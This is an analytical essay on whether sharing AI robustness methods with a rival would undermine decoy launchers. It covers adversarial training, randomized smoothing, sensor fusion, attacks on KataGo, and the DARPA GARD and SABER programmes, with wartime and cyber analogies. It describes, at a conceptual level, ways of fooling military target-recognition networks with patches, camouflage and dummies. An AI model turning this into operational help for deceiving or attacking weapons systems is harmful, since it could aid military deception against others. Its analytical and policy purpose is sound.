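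This is a real improvement, since the small undefended network in RAND's experiment fell to 8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a cruder attack. But a defended radar network that recognises 98% of military vehicles in ordinary images still gets a quarter of them wrong when someone tampers with the images. Another radar network that the team trained was more accurate under attack (83.8%) but less accurate on ordinary images (94.8%). The newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

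Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the defended networks on the leaderboard with undefended networks of the same design and found that the defended ones scored lower by an average of 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100. An army that expects its enemy to try deception only occasionally might reasonably decide against adversarial training.

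For the owner of the dummies, the limit ε matters more than any of these figures. Adversarial training aims to protect the network only against changes of up to ε in each pixel, which is a few percent of brightness. A plywood launcher in an empty field changes thousands of pixels by far more than that. The picture is also an accurate photograph of an object built to look like a launcher, so the network has to decide whether the launcher is real, which adversarial training does not teach.

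Adversarial training could even make a rival's network worse at spotting dummies. It rewards the network for giving the same answer to any two images that differ only slightly. If a dummy differs only slightly from a real launcher, perhaps by a missing cable or a shadow that falls a little wrong, the training pushes the network to ignore the detail that gives the dummy away. Whether this happens in practice would depend on how closely the dummies resemble real launchers. But a sharer that teaches only adversarial training probably loses very little of its ability to fool the rival with dummies.

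### Voting over noisy copies

Adversarial training comes without a proof, and an attacker with a better search may find a change that the training missed. Randomized smoothing does come with one. The idea is to add random noise to an image many times, classify each noisy copy, and give the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no attacker can change that answer without moving the image by more than a certain distance:

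R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the network answers "truck" for 90% of the noisy copies and "launcher" for the other 10%, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

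The proof works because noise hides small changes. If an attacker moves the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance and still mostly overlaps the original cloud, so the attacker can change only a limited share of the votes. In the example, a move of 0.64, which is 1.28 times the noise strength, could at worst reduce "truck" from 90% to 50% and raise "launcher" from 10% to 50%. That would tie the vote, and any smaller move leaves "truck" ahead.

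Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In a grey image of 128 by 128 pixels, a distance of 0.64 allows an attacker to change every pixel by half a percent. Turning one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1, which exceeds the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues' best-known result is a network that was provably correct on 49% of ImageNet pictures within a distance of 0.5. This was a remarkable achievement in 2019, but decoys, tarpaulins and coats of paint all make larger changes.

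Smoothing has done badly in tests outside this narrow case. On the cars with patches, Wang and colleagues found that it did worse than the other defences they compared. Even a harmless random patch lowered the model's confidence to 0.46. They also consider the method impractical because it needs thousands of runs for every frame of video. That matters less for satellites, where the rival may have only a few dozen suspicious objects to check.

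Radar images pose a further problem for smoothing. Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, applied it to radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle. With very weak noise (σ = 0.002), the network classified 99% of clean images correctly, but a standard attack cut its accuracy to zero. With noise five times stronger, it classified only 29% correctly even without an attack. The comparison may be a little unfair, because smoothing works well only if the network can already cope with noise, and the paper does not describe any training on noisy images. But weak noise can't offer much protection in any case, since at σ = 0.002 even a 99% vote gives a certified radius of less than 0.005.

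Brignac and colleagues propose replacing the noise with new viewpoints. A generative model takes the radar image and produces ten plausible views of the same vehicle from other angles, and the classifier votes on those. Against an attack that simulates three extra reflecting points on the vehicle, this was right 86% of the time, compared with 31% for the undefended network. Accuracy on unattacked images also rose, from 90% to 95%. The paper lists adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the viewpoint generator and plans around it, as future work, and many promising defences have failed against such attacks. The method would do nothing against a full-sized dummy, because the generated views would show the dummy too.

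### What happens when the attacker adapts

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its GARD programme to find defences against broad categories of attack, because existing defences, according to its *GARD* page, tend to be highly specific. The board game Go is a good test of whether broader defences are possible, because its rules are fixed, each player has a limited choice of moves, and Go programs play far better than people. Yet in 2023 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. It tricks KataGo into building a ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. The same opponent loses to human amateurs.

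*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) examines three ways of repairing this weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, adding positions with such rings to the program's training games. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against it, using only 8% as much computing as the defence, the attacker's win rate rose to 92%. Another attacker learned a different trick, which makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The developer added positions from the new attacks too, but a newly trained attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used more than 65,000 search steps per move.

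The team also ran a nine-round arms race in which attacker and defender took turns to learn. The final defender beat the earlier attackers nearly every time. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move, which is still enough for superhuman play. At 4,096 steps the attacker won only 4%, so the race did help. The team then replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against that version.

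KataGo's developer later pointed out, in a reply under *Beyond the Board*, a post on these experiments, that the attacks on the arms-race defender and on the transformer still exploit rings of stones. The defenders kept failing at one thing that any amateur can learn, which I think is worse news for defenders than a variety of tricks would have been. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two kinds of network and cut the original attacker's success from 70% to 24% in a test based on 24 of its games. That is a good result, but all three of Tseng's defences also weakened the original attacker.

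Hardening may still work against dummy launchers, so a state can't assume it is safe to share its methods. The Go attackers had a great advantage over the owner of the launchers. They could run the defended program on any position and train against it for as long as they could pay, whereas the owner can't submit dummies to the rival's network and see which ones it accepts. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack is easy. A warehouse full of dummies is a fixed attack, because the owner can't rebuild sixty launchers in a crisis the way Russian painters can change a truck's stripes overnight. More capable networks tend to be somewhat harder to fool, but KataGo's superhuman play did not protect it, so the rival can't rely on general progress to expose the dummies.

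### Checking one sensor against another

A rival can also expose some decoys without changing the network, by giving it data from other kinds of sensors. Russia's foam drones are convincing only on radar. A dummy launcher may look real in a photograph but appear cold to a thermal sensor, because it has no engine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera system accepts 90% of real launchers and 70% of dummies. The rival adds a heat sensor that accepts 94% of launchers and 29% of dummies, and treats an object as a launcher only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, the pair accepts about 85% of launchers (0.90 × 0.94) and 20% of dummies (0.70 × 0.29). The rival misses a few more real launchers but rejects most of the dummies it used to accept. This is why a second sensor can achieve more than any amount of training on the first.

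The owner can respond by putting a heater in each dummy. If the heat sensor then accepts 90% of them, the two sensors together accept 63%, and the rival has gained little. But every extra sensor gives the decoy builder another signal to copy, and each copy costs money and can go wrong. A dummy that has to fool a camera, a heat sensor and a radar starts to cost as much as a truck. Chinese doctrine already anticipates this sort of contest.

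The rule that both sensors must agree also makes it easier to hide real equipment. Suppose that stripes make the camera software miss a truck 60% of the time and that the heat sensor misses it 10% of the time. If the rival requires both sensors to agree, the truck escapes 64% of the time. If it acts on a report from either sensor, the truck escapes only 6% of the time, but the rival would accept 79% of the unheated dummies, more than with the camera alone. Engineers can reduce this tradeoff by adding up the sensors' scores instead of counting yes-or-no reports, but they can't remove it. An enemy who both hides real launchers and displays false ones, as Russian troops do with their guns, exploits both kinds of error.

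Cross-checking is also the only one of the four methods that helps much against jamming. Training cannot recover a signal lost in noise, but a camera still works when the radar is jammed. The main difficulty with cross-checking mobile launchers is that a camera satellite and a radar satellite may pass over the same road hours apart, and the launcher or dummy may have moved in between.

### When the decoy sends the same signal

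Robustness methods can help only if something in the measurements separates the dummy from the launcher. Suppose a sensor measures x, and dummies produce every value of x exactly as often as launchers do. A classifier that receives only x will then accept the same share of dummies as of launchers, whatever rule it applies. Training changes the rule but cannot recover information that the sensor did not capture.

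Real dummies fall short of this, and the argument extends to them. Draw one curve for how often launchers produce each measurement and another for how often dummies do. The area that lies under both curves is the overlap, which is 1 if the two kinds of object are indistinguishable and 0 if they never look alike. For any classifier,

(share of launchers accepted) − (share of dummies accepted) ≤ 1 − overlap.

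If the overlap between the sensor readings of launchers and dummies is 0.8, any classifier that accepts 85% of launchers must also accept at least 65% of dummies. Better training can bring a classifier up to this limit but not past it. The limit depends on the objects and the sensor, so the rival can loosen it by buying a sharper camera or a second kind of sensor, and the launchers' owner can tighten it by building better dummies.

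At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a launcher 15 metres long is 50 pixels long, so a dummy only has to look right at that level of detail. A network that also receives last week's images has more evidence, since a launcher that never moves, or that no soldier ever visits, is probably a dummy. An object's surroundings may therefore matter as much as its shape. Radar classifiers seem to rely on surroundings more than their designers intend. *SRAW-Attack (2026)* describes networks that appear robust because they recognise a vehicle partly by the ground around it, so tampering with the vehicle itself has less effect. Such a network would score well in a robustness test but accept a poor dummy in a clearing where a real launcher might plausibly be.

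The blacking-out method of Wang and colleagues would stop a model from relying on an object's surroundings by forcing it to judge the object alone. But this discards the tyre tracks, guards and cables that might help an analyst tell whether a launcher is real. A method that defeats patches may therefore make dummies more effective.

### Thirty munitions and eighty targets

How much less effective a deception becomes when the rival's software improves depends on how many munitions the rival has. Suppose the owner has 20 launchers and 60 dummies, and the rival has 30 munitions, each of which destroys whatever it is aimed at. The rival fires once at each object its software accepts, choosing at random if it accepts more than 30.

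With the camera alone, the software classifies 18 launchers and 42 dummies as launchers. The rival has munitions for half of these 60 targets, so it destroys about 9 of the real launchers and leaves 11. Firing at random among all 80 objects would destroy 7.5, so the software barely helps.

Suppose the rival now has the hardened system, which accepts 85% of launchers and 20% of dummies. It reports 29 objects as launchers, of which 17 are real and 12 are dummies. The rival has more than enough munitions to shoot at all 29, so it destroys all 17 launchers and the dummies save none. The other three launchers survive because the software missed them. Against the weaker software, the dummies saved 9 launchers, because without them the rival would have destroyed 18.

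So a method that still lets through one dummy in five has made 60 dummies worthless, because the rival has more munitions than there are launchers. With only 10 munitions, it would destroy 3 launchers with the old system and about 6 with the new one, and the dummies would still be useful. The same software improvement can halve the value of a deception or end it, depending on the size of the rival's arsenal.

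The owner could bring the rival back down to 9 launchers by adding dummies, but at their present quality it would need about 200, since the hardened system would then accept 40 of them along with the 17 launchers. Or it could keep 60 and improve them. If their overlap with real launchers rose to 0.8, the rival's software would have to accept at least 39 of the 60 to keep accepting 17 launchers, and the rival would again destroy about 9. The cost of either remedy is a fair estimate of what the sharer loses by teaching the rival a method that works.

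Adversarial training and randomized smoothing protect against changes far smaller than a dummy, so neither is likely to take the rival from 70% to 20%. Retraining could if the rival had good pictures of dummies, and so could a heat sensor. The sharer might teach the rival how to combine sensors, but it presumably won't teach the rival what the sharer's own dummies look like, because that would give them away.

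The owner can test for itself how exposed its dummies are. It can photograph its launchers and dummies with its own satellites, have its best engineers apply every robustness method they know, and see how far apart they can push the rates at which a classifier accepts each as a real launcher. If they fail even with a sharper camera than the rival's, sharing the methods poses little threat to the dummies. If they succeed in a week, the dummies are poor, and the rival's engineers may discover this without help.

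## What a rival would gain beyond what is already public

Adversarial training, randomized smoothing and the other methods that might expose the dummy launchers all come from public papers, which the rival's engineers can study without help from the owner of the dummies. By refusing to help, the owner withholds only what those engineers would not soon have learned on their own.

One rough measure of this gain is the time the rival saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival needs 24 months to harden its launcher-hunting software on its own and 18 months with help. Sharing then matters only if a war starts between months 18 and 24. Before that the rival would still be using the old software, and after that it would have the hardened software either way. Six months could still be important if AI is improving quickly by then, as RAND fears.

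### Who benefits from a published paper

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) consider the closely related question of whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to protect against misuse. To judge this, they ask whether the attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from someone else, which they call counterfactual possession. They also ask whether the attackers could absorb the research, since a paper full of mathematics is no use to a group with nobody who can apply it.

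A group that meets one of these two conditions is less likely to meet the other. A group with few trained engineers can't use a paper on adversarial training, and a group with many would probably have worked out the method without it. The paper is most useful to groups in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A large power with strong universities is probably above this zone for robustness methods. A poorer state with a few dozen capable engineers may be inside it, so sharing a method with that state might do the sharer considerable harm even if sharing it with a large power would do none.

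Shevlane and Dafoe also consider sufficiency, which is whether a publication contains enough to act on. A paper may describe a method perfectly but still leave out the data, equipment or practical skill that a reader needs to make it work.

Shevlane and Dafoe then consider whether people can protect themselves once the knowledge is out. Computer security researchers often publish flaws in software because the maker can write a fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers should not assume their field works this way. The owner of the dummies is in an even worse position than most, because a software update can't fix sixty plywood launchers.

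Robustness methods fit this scheme awkwardly because they are a form of protection. For most purposes that makes them the safest kind of research to publish, but the launcher owner wants its rival to stay unprotected.

### GARD: tools for everyone

DARPA has twice had to decide how much of its work on deceiving AI to make public. One case was GARD, a programme that funded defences against such deception. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced that GARD researchers had put their tools on a public website. The main tool, Armory, is a virtual testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that existed before GARD and that the programme expanded. GARD also released APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool detection software in real scenes. Google contributed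 a set of defences it knew to be broken, so that researchers could practise finding out why.

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said in *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, that the main reason for this openness was to get AI defences into wide use before large-scale attacks began. Engineers had connected the world's computers before they thought much about malicious users, and people who defend ordinary software have been catching up ever since.

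Draper was also thinking about civilians. If a large share of a city's cars drove themselves, an enemy could paralyse the city by making them crash, without attacking anything military. Countries also buy software from one another, so safe American software would be of limited use if Canadian software had holes. He therefore called GARD "not a uniquely American project". Part of IBM's team worked in Ireland, and foreign universities could apply for funding.

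His remaining argument was that publishing defences would improve them. DARPA quotes him comparing the field to cryptography, where experts improve their designs by publishing them and inviting others to break them. He did not expect anyone to find a permanent defence, but he argued that if developers everywhere used the same toolbox, a community could respond to each new attack and send the new defence to all of them at once.

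When the interviewer raised growing friction between countries, Draper replied that an open society does well when individuals have power, and that GARD chose open source to support that model. That political case for openness doesn't settle whether a rival's army would benefit. GARD's tools may do much more for the makers of cars, trains and power grids than for any army. If so, publishing them would be right even if an enemy's target-recognition software improved slightly.

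But the Pentagon did not publish everything. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, says the agency gave the same tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could then adapt them to military needs. Draper had expected something like this, with GARD serving developers in general and a related programme focusing more on the military, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

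### SABER: a team of attackers

GARD wound down in 2024. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA invited American companies to help build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team would attack AI-enabled vehicles in realistic field exercises with a combination of altered objects, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic interference. DARPA explained that researchers had mostly tested such attacks in laboratories, with full access to the model and perfect control of its inputs. It considered their effect on a real battlefield an open question, which is consistent with RAND's experience with the Jeep.

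SABER has two exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that is driving itself across rough terrain. In the other, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week. DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

score = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack. T and C are the attack's time and cost, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that depend on the mission. Suppose the weights are one third each, and an attack leaves a vehicle with 60% of its speed while using 50% of the maximum time and 40% of the maximum cost. The average of the three is 0.5, so the score is 2. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% over each exercise, to 2.8 in this example. A rival would value these measurements because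 no academic benchmark measures how quickly and cheaply a deception works in the field.

DARPA therefore restricts who can find out. The solicitation excludes non-American organisations and individuals. Contractors need at least three American managers with SECRET clearances, and they must ask DARPA before publishing any result. DARPA sent the classification guide only to eligible organisations that requested it.

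DARPA's answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), were slightly more flexible about who may do the work. Permanent residents of the United States may do some of it, but none of the classified or controlled parts, and everyone at the field exercises needs a clearance. DARPA also wrote that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will tell the vehicles' developers what it found, but others are responsible for making the vehicles more robust.

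When a bidder asked about attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope". The same techniques can therefore expose a weakness in an American drone or bring down an enemy's. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists the Pentagon's testing office, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency among SABER's partners. The testing office would want to find weaknesses in American drones, while Cyber Command and the NSA might want to use the techniques for both purposes.

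The contracts followed in 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop attacks in the physical world. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists another for Lockheed Martin, worth up to $4.7 million, for which DARPA received 51 bids.

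None of the three gives dates or results for the exercises. DARPA had planned to begin in November 2025, but Lockheed Martin's contract runs from 1 February 2026. If the rest of the timetable also moved back three months, the ground-vehicle experiments began around June 2026 and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will follow in March.

### Where the Pentagon draws the line

The Pentagon was content to let anyone download the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which contains attacks as well as defences because nobody can test a defence without them. It keeps to itself how the attacks apply to particular military equipment, such as which attack works on which vehicle, at what cost and in what weather. It has also publicly described SABER's goals, budget categories and scoring formula, which suggests that it regards the general idea as harmless.

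The difference in secrecy between SABER and GARD is only modest evidence of how American officials view counter-AI options. SABER's secrecy protects the weak points of American vehicles, which the Pentagon would want to hide even if it had no plans to deceive anyone. DARPA says the work is secret because it will probably reveal how military systems perform. The programmes also began years apart, and officials may have grown more cautious between them. Nothing in the documents indicates that anyone considered how GARD would help a Chinese target-recognition network and decided that this was acceptable.

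A rival can already download GARD's tools, so it would gain almost nothing if American officials handed them over. SABER's results would be a real gain, because they would show which deceptions worked on American vehicles, and the rival could train its own software to resist them. But Washington keeps these results from most Americans and is very unlikely to give them to China. Cooperation would therefore have to fall somewhere between the two, as advice on how to use public tools well.

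A rival with its own drones could also run exercises like SABER's and learn much the same things about drones in general. SABER's three contracts total less than $13 million, a small sum for a large military, although this excludes the vehicles and test ranges. The rival still would not learn how its own software copes with decoys it has never seen.

### What China already publishes and sells

Chinese researchers have been among the leaders in this field for almost a decade. In 2017 Google researchers ran a competition in attacking and defending image classifiers, and students from Tsinghua University in Beijing won all three events. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, has released AdvBox, a free toolbox that does some of the same things as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

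The best example is in the RobustBench rankings. The most robust ImageNet network there came from a University of Massachusetts team, which started with a network trained by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua and Alibaba. They had released it with *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. The American team added a step that filters out small variations in the network's internal signals, which raised its accuracy under attack from 59.6% to 62.1%. On this benchmark, at least, American researchers gained from Chinese openness.

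Chinese companies sell the same expertise. RealAI, which Tsinghua researchers founded in 2018, offers a platform called RealSafe that attacks a customer's model to find its weaknesses and suggests defences. In 2021 the company demonstrated the danger by printing a calculated pattern on a pair of glasses, which a tester used to unlock 19 of 20 phones that belonged to someone else. An army could start by hiring such a company to find out whether its image classifier was easy to fool.

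Military researchers also publish work on deceiving AI. *FCA* (2022), a paper on vehicle camouflage, describes how to calculate a pattern that covers a whole vehicle and hides it from detection software at many viewing angles. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute. People who can design such a pattern understand the weakness it exploits and can train their own networks to resist it.

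None of this shows how well China's satellite analysts use the methods. A network that does well on photographs of dogs and teapots may not do well on radar images of trucks, and the people who win competitions may never work for the army. But armies keep their best work secret, so the public papers probably understate what China can do. China would have nearly all of the methods even if no one shared them, so the main concern for the owner of the launchers is whatever the papers leave out.

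### What the papers leave out

Of the things a rival lacks, computing power matters least, because a state that has imaging satellites can easily afford the extra computing that adversarial training requires. A shortage of the most advanced chips might limit a rival's training of very large models, but a network that sorts satellite images of trucks does not have to be large.

Images are harder to get than robustness methods. A rival needs pictures of launchers from its own satellites, at the angles and resolution it will have in a war, and a paper on randomized smoothing contains none. Armies also build signature libraries, which record how equipment looks to radar and heat sensors, and test datasets, which are used to check whether a network works. Sharing these would help the rival much more than sharing a method would, but they aren't robustness methods, and a government can easily share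 the methods without them.

To recognize the dummies, the rival most needs pictures that it knows show one. It can't find these in any paper or buy them from RealAI, but it could get them from a spy or from a careless exercise in the open. The sharer could also give something away by accident. If its engineers keep advising the rival to add a heat sensor, the rival may guess that the dummies are cold.

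Unwritten know-how is the hardest ingredient to judge. RAND's team failed to reproduce some published attacks, and published defences are at least as unreliable. DARPA noted in 2021 that researchers often believe a defence works against a range of attacks until a small change in the attack defeats it. Experienced engineers learn to spot such failures, and Google's broken defences are partly meant to teach this skill. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) found something similar in nuclear safety, where rivals could transfer complex technology only if scientists also passed on unwritten knowledge through close, trusting contact.

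An experienced adviser also knows which papers to ignore. A sharer who tells the rival's engineers which three defences to try may save them a year of testing. This gain is easy to overlook because the defences would already be public.

How much a rival gains from such advice depends on its own expertise. Researchers at Tsinghua and Alibaba already know which defences survive attack, so a visiting American could tell them little about image classifiers, though perhaps more about testing a whole weapon in the field. A state in the Goldilocks zone might gain several years. It can read the same papers, but it may have nobody who has trained a robust network.

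The expected loss from sharing was about 24% of the deception's value when each of the four probabilities was 0.7. If, again with invented numbers, the chance that China would not soon master the published methods by itself is only 10%, the loss falls to about 3%. If the sharer instead sends experts to work with the rival's engineers for a year, and there is a 50% chance that the rival would soon have learned the same things anyway, the loss is about 17%. The 3% and 17% figures still assume a 70% chance that what the rival learns will expose the dummies. That seems far too high for adversarial training, but it might be about right for a year of advice on combining sensors.

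## How long a hidden weakness stays usable

The rival may discover that the launchers are dummies even if nobody shares robustness methods with it. A spy could photograph the warehouse, or a sharper satellite could show that the dummies' wheels never touch the ground. If that happens before a war, the owner has gained nothing by refusing to share. Premise 4 is that, without sharing, the deception would last until a war, which is plausible for some deceptions and almost impossible for others.

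A deception can stop working because the enemy sees it in use, a spy or defector reveals it, or the enemy's own engineers have the same idea. Its owner hesitates to use it, since the first use gives the enemy a sample to study. The owner also hesitates to tell its own forces, although they may need to prepare for the enemy copying it.

### The foil that Britain held back

In 1942 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had a cheap way to confuse German radar by scattering metal strips from the air, but the War Cabinet would not let bomber crews use it. The method was code-named Window. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength returns a strong echo, so a cloud of strips can hide a bomber or look like hundreds of bombers. Joan Curran, a scientist at Britain's radar laboratory, cut up copper foil for the first trial and saw it disturb a ground radar's whole display, according to IEEE AESS's *The History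 Column* (2020).

Germany's Würzburg radar, which guided anti-aircraft guns, searchlights and night fighters, had a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres. O'Dell explains in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that strips about 27 centimetres long would jam it. They would also degrade Lichtenstein, the night fighters' onboard radar.

Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, wanted Window to protect his crews. Between August and December 1942 his force lost an average of 4.5% of its bombers on each raid, and RAF studies had found that a 5% loss rate over three months would make a bomber force unacceptably weak. But the Germans would find the strips on the ground and work out what they were for, and Britain had no way to protect its own radars from them. Frederick Lindemann, the government's leading scientific adviser, warned that the German air force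 could copy the trick and launch a new Blitz, according to the encyclopedia article *Chaff (countermeasure)*. The War Cabinet decided against Harris.

German scientists already had the same idea, which they called Düppel, and their commanders had the same fear. Neither side was sure that the other knew, according to the Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")*. O'Dell writes that the results of German trials in 1942 so alarmed Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, that he banned further experiments, even on countermeasures.

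The ban cannot have stopped all work on countermeasures. *Düppel considerations* summarises a wartime German timetable in which the air ministry called for immediate countermeasures in October 1942. In January 1943 a test station suggested using the Doppler effect, the slight change in an echo's frequency when the object is moving. An aircraft flies fast and foil only drifts, so a radar that measured the change could tell them apart. Germany still had no such radar in service by the summer, perhaps because secrecy had slowed the work too much.

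By then most German bombers were in Russia and few were raiding British cities, while far more British bombers were flying to Germany than a year earlier, according to The History Man at Large (2011), a history blog. Engineers had also modified British radars to limit the effect of foil. On 15 July 1943 the government agreed that the benefits of using foil now outweighed the risks. It did so because Britain had become less vulnerable to foil, not because it had discovered that Germany knew the secret.

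### What the foil achieved

In the first minutes of 25 July, 746 bombers on their way to Hamburg began dropping 92 million strips, which produced radar echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. Until then, a ground controller had used Würzburg radars to steer a fighter towards a bomber inside a box of sky about 20 miles wide. Now the controllers could not tell which echoes were bombers, and one told a pilot that there were "too many hostiles". Bomber crews saw the searchlights wave about aimlessly.

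The RAF lost 1.5% of its force that night. It had lost 7.2% in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier, so Window may have saved around 40 bombers. But the advantage shrank quickly, and the RAF lost 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1% in its next three raids on the city, all within ten days.

The Germans recovered first by changing their tactics. They stopped steering each fighter to one bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the position of the whole bomber stream. The foil cloud helped them by marking the stream's route. Fighters flew into the stream and searched for bombers by eye. They first did this in strength on the night of 17 August, about three and a half weeks after Window's first use, and destroyed 7% of the bombers attacking the rocket research site at Peenemünde.

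New equipment took longer. German engineers demonstrated a Doppler modification for the Würzburg, called Würzlaus, on 10 August and an improved version a month later. They were this quick partly because somebody had proposed the idea in January. By early 1944 most night fighters also carried a new radar, SN-2, whose frequencies the foil did not affect. Average British losses over Germany rose from 4.1% in November 1943 to 6.3% in January 1944, and in a March raid on Nuremberg the RAF lost 95 of 795 bombers. The failure of Window explains only part of the increase, because German fighters had also learned to home in on British bombers' own radar signals.

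The same foil still degraded the radars of anti-aircraft guns on most nights eight months after Hamburg, and seven months after engineers had shown a fix. On 24 March 1944, however, strong winds scattered both the strips and the bombers, and O'Dell reports that radar-guided guns accounted for 50 of the 72 aircraft lost. Modifying many radars evidently took much longer than building one that worked. A rival could retrain a neural network and send it to every analyst's computer within days, but it cannot easily replace the sensor on a satellite.

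Lindemann's fear came true only in part. German bombers dropped foil over London early in 1944 and reported good results, but they were too few to bring back the Blitz. With hindsight, Britain probably waited too long to use Window. Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* dates the successful tests of Window to early 1943, and Harris was losing bombers all that spring. But British leaders could not know what German laboratories were working on, and a new Blitz would have been far worse than a few more months of losses.

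### Whether to keep a software flaw

American intelligence agencies face a similar choice when they discover a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. They can use it to break into an enemy's computers, or they can report it and protect everyone who runs the software, including Americans. The government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from the Obama administration. The public first saw how the process worked in November 2017, when the United States Government (2017) released an unclassified charter. Dark Reading (2017) links the release to the Shadow Brokers, a group that had leaked secret attack tools from the National Security Agency (NSA) the year before. Attackers later used leaked government tools against computers in many countries.

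Under the charter, an agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other participating agencies, including the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense, Commerce, State and the Treasury. If the agencies disagree, a review board of their representatives tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. The charter favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

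The charter lists considerations in four groups:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and whether users would install a patch.
- Operations: how useful the flaw is to American agencies, and whether they have another way to get the same result.
- Commerce: what would happen to the government's relations with companies if they learned that it had known.
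- Foreign relations: what would happen with other governments.

Most of these questions would also help the owner of the dummies, who should ask how likely the rival is to see through them unaided and whether the owner has another way to protect its launchers. But the strongest argument for reporting a software flaw is that one's own citizens use the same product. American hospitals don't depend on the rival's launcher-hunting network, so a weakness in that network puts few people at risk directly. The argument is much stronger for sharing general robustness methods, which also protect cars and power grids, than for sharing a list of the rival's particular mistakes.

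Software flaws also seem to be staying secret for less time because of AI. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that governments may run short of flaws to exploit if companies use AI to find and fix their own, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must now change.

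Even a hint can be enough to expose a hidden weakness. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Advice to add a heat sensor could be such a hint. AI agents can test a suspicion about software at once by attacking a copy of it, but the rival has no copy of the dummies. To confirm the hint, it would need a satellite with a heat sensor and a dummy in the open.

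Finding a flaw is also easier than removing it. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July. Hendrix and Faler describe outages in November at Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which suggest that hurried patches are breaking things.

### Why a model is harder to repair

Programmers can usually trace a software bug to particular lines of code, and correcting those lines protects every computer that installs the patch from that bug. But a neural network's mistakes come from the combined effect of all its weights, so developers have to retrain it, which changes many of its answers at once.

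In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, Hoffman (2021) examines what this difference would mean if states used machine learning to defend their computer networks. He quotes the security researchers Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who compare existing defences to a game of "whack-a-mole" because closing one weakness leaves others open. Another team defeated 13 published defences. The later Go experiments fit the same pattern.

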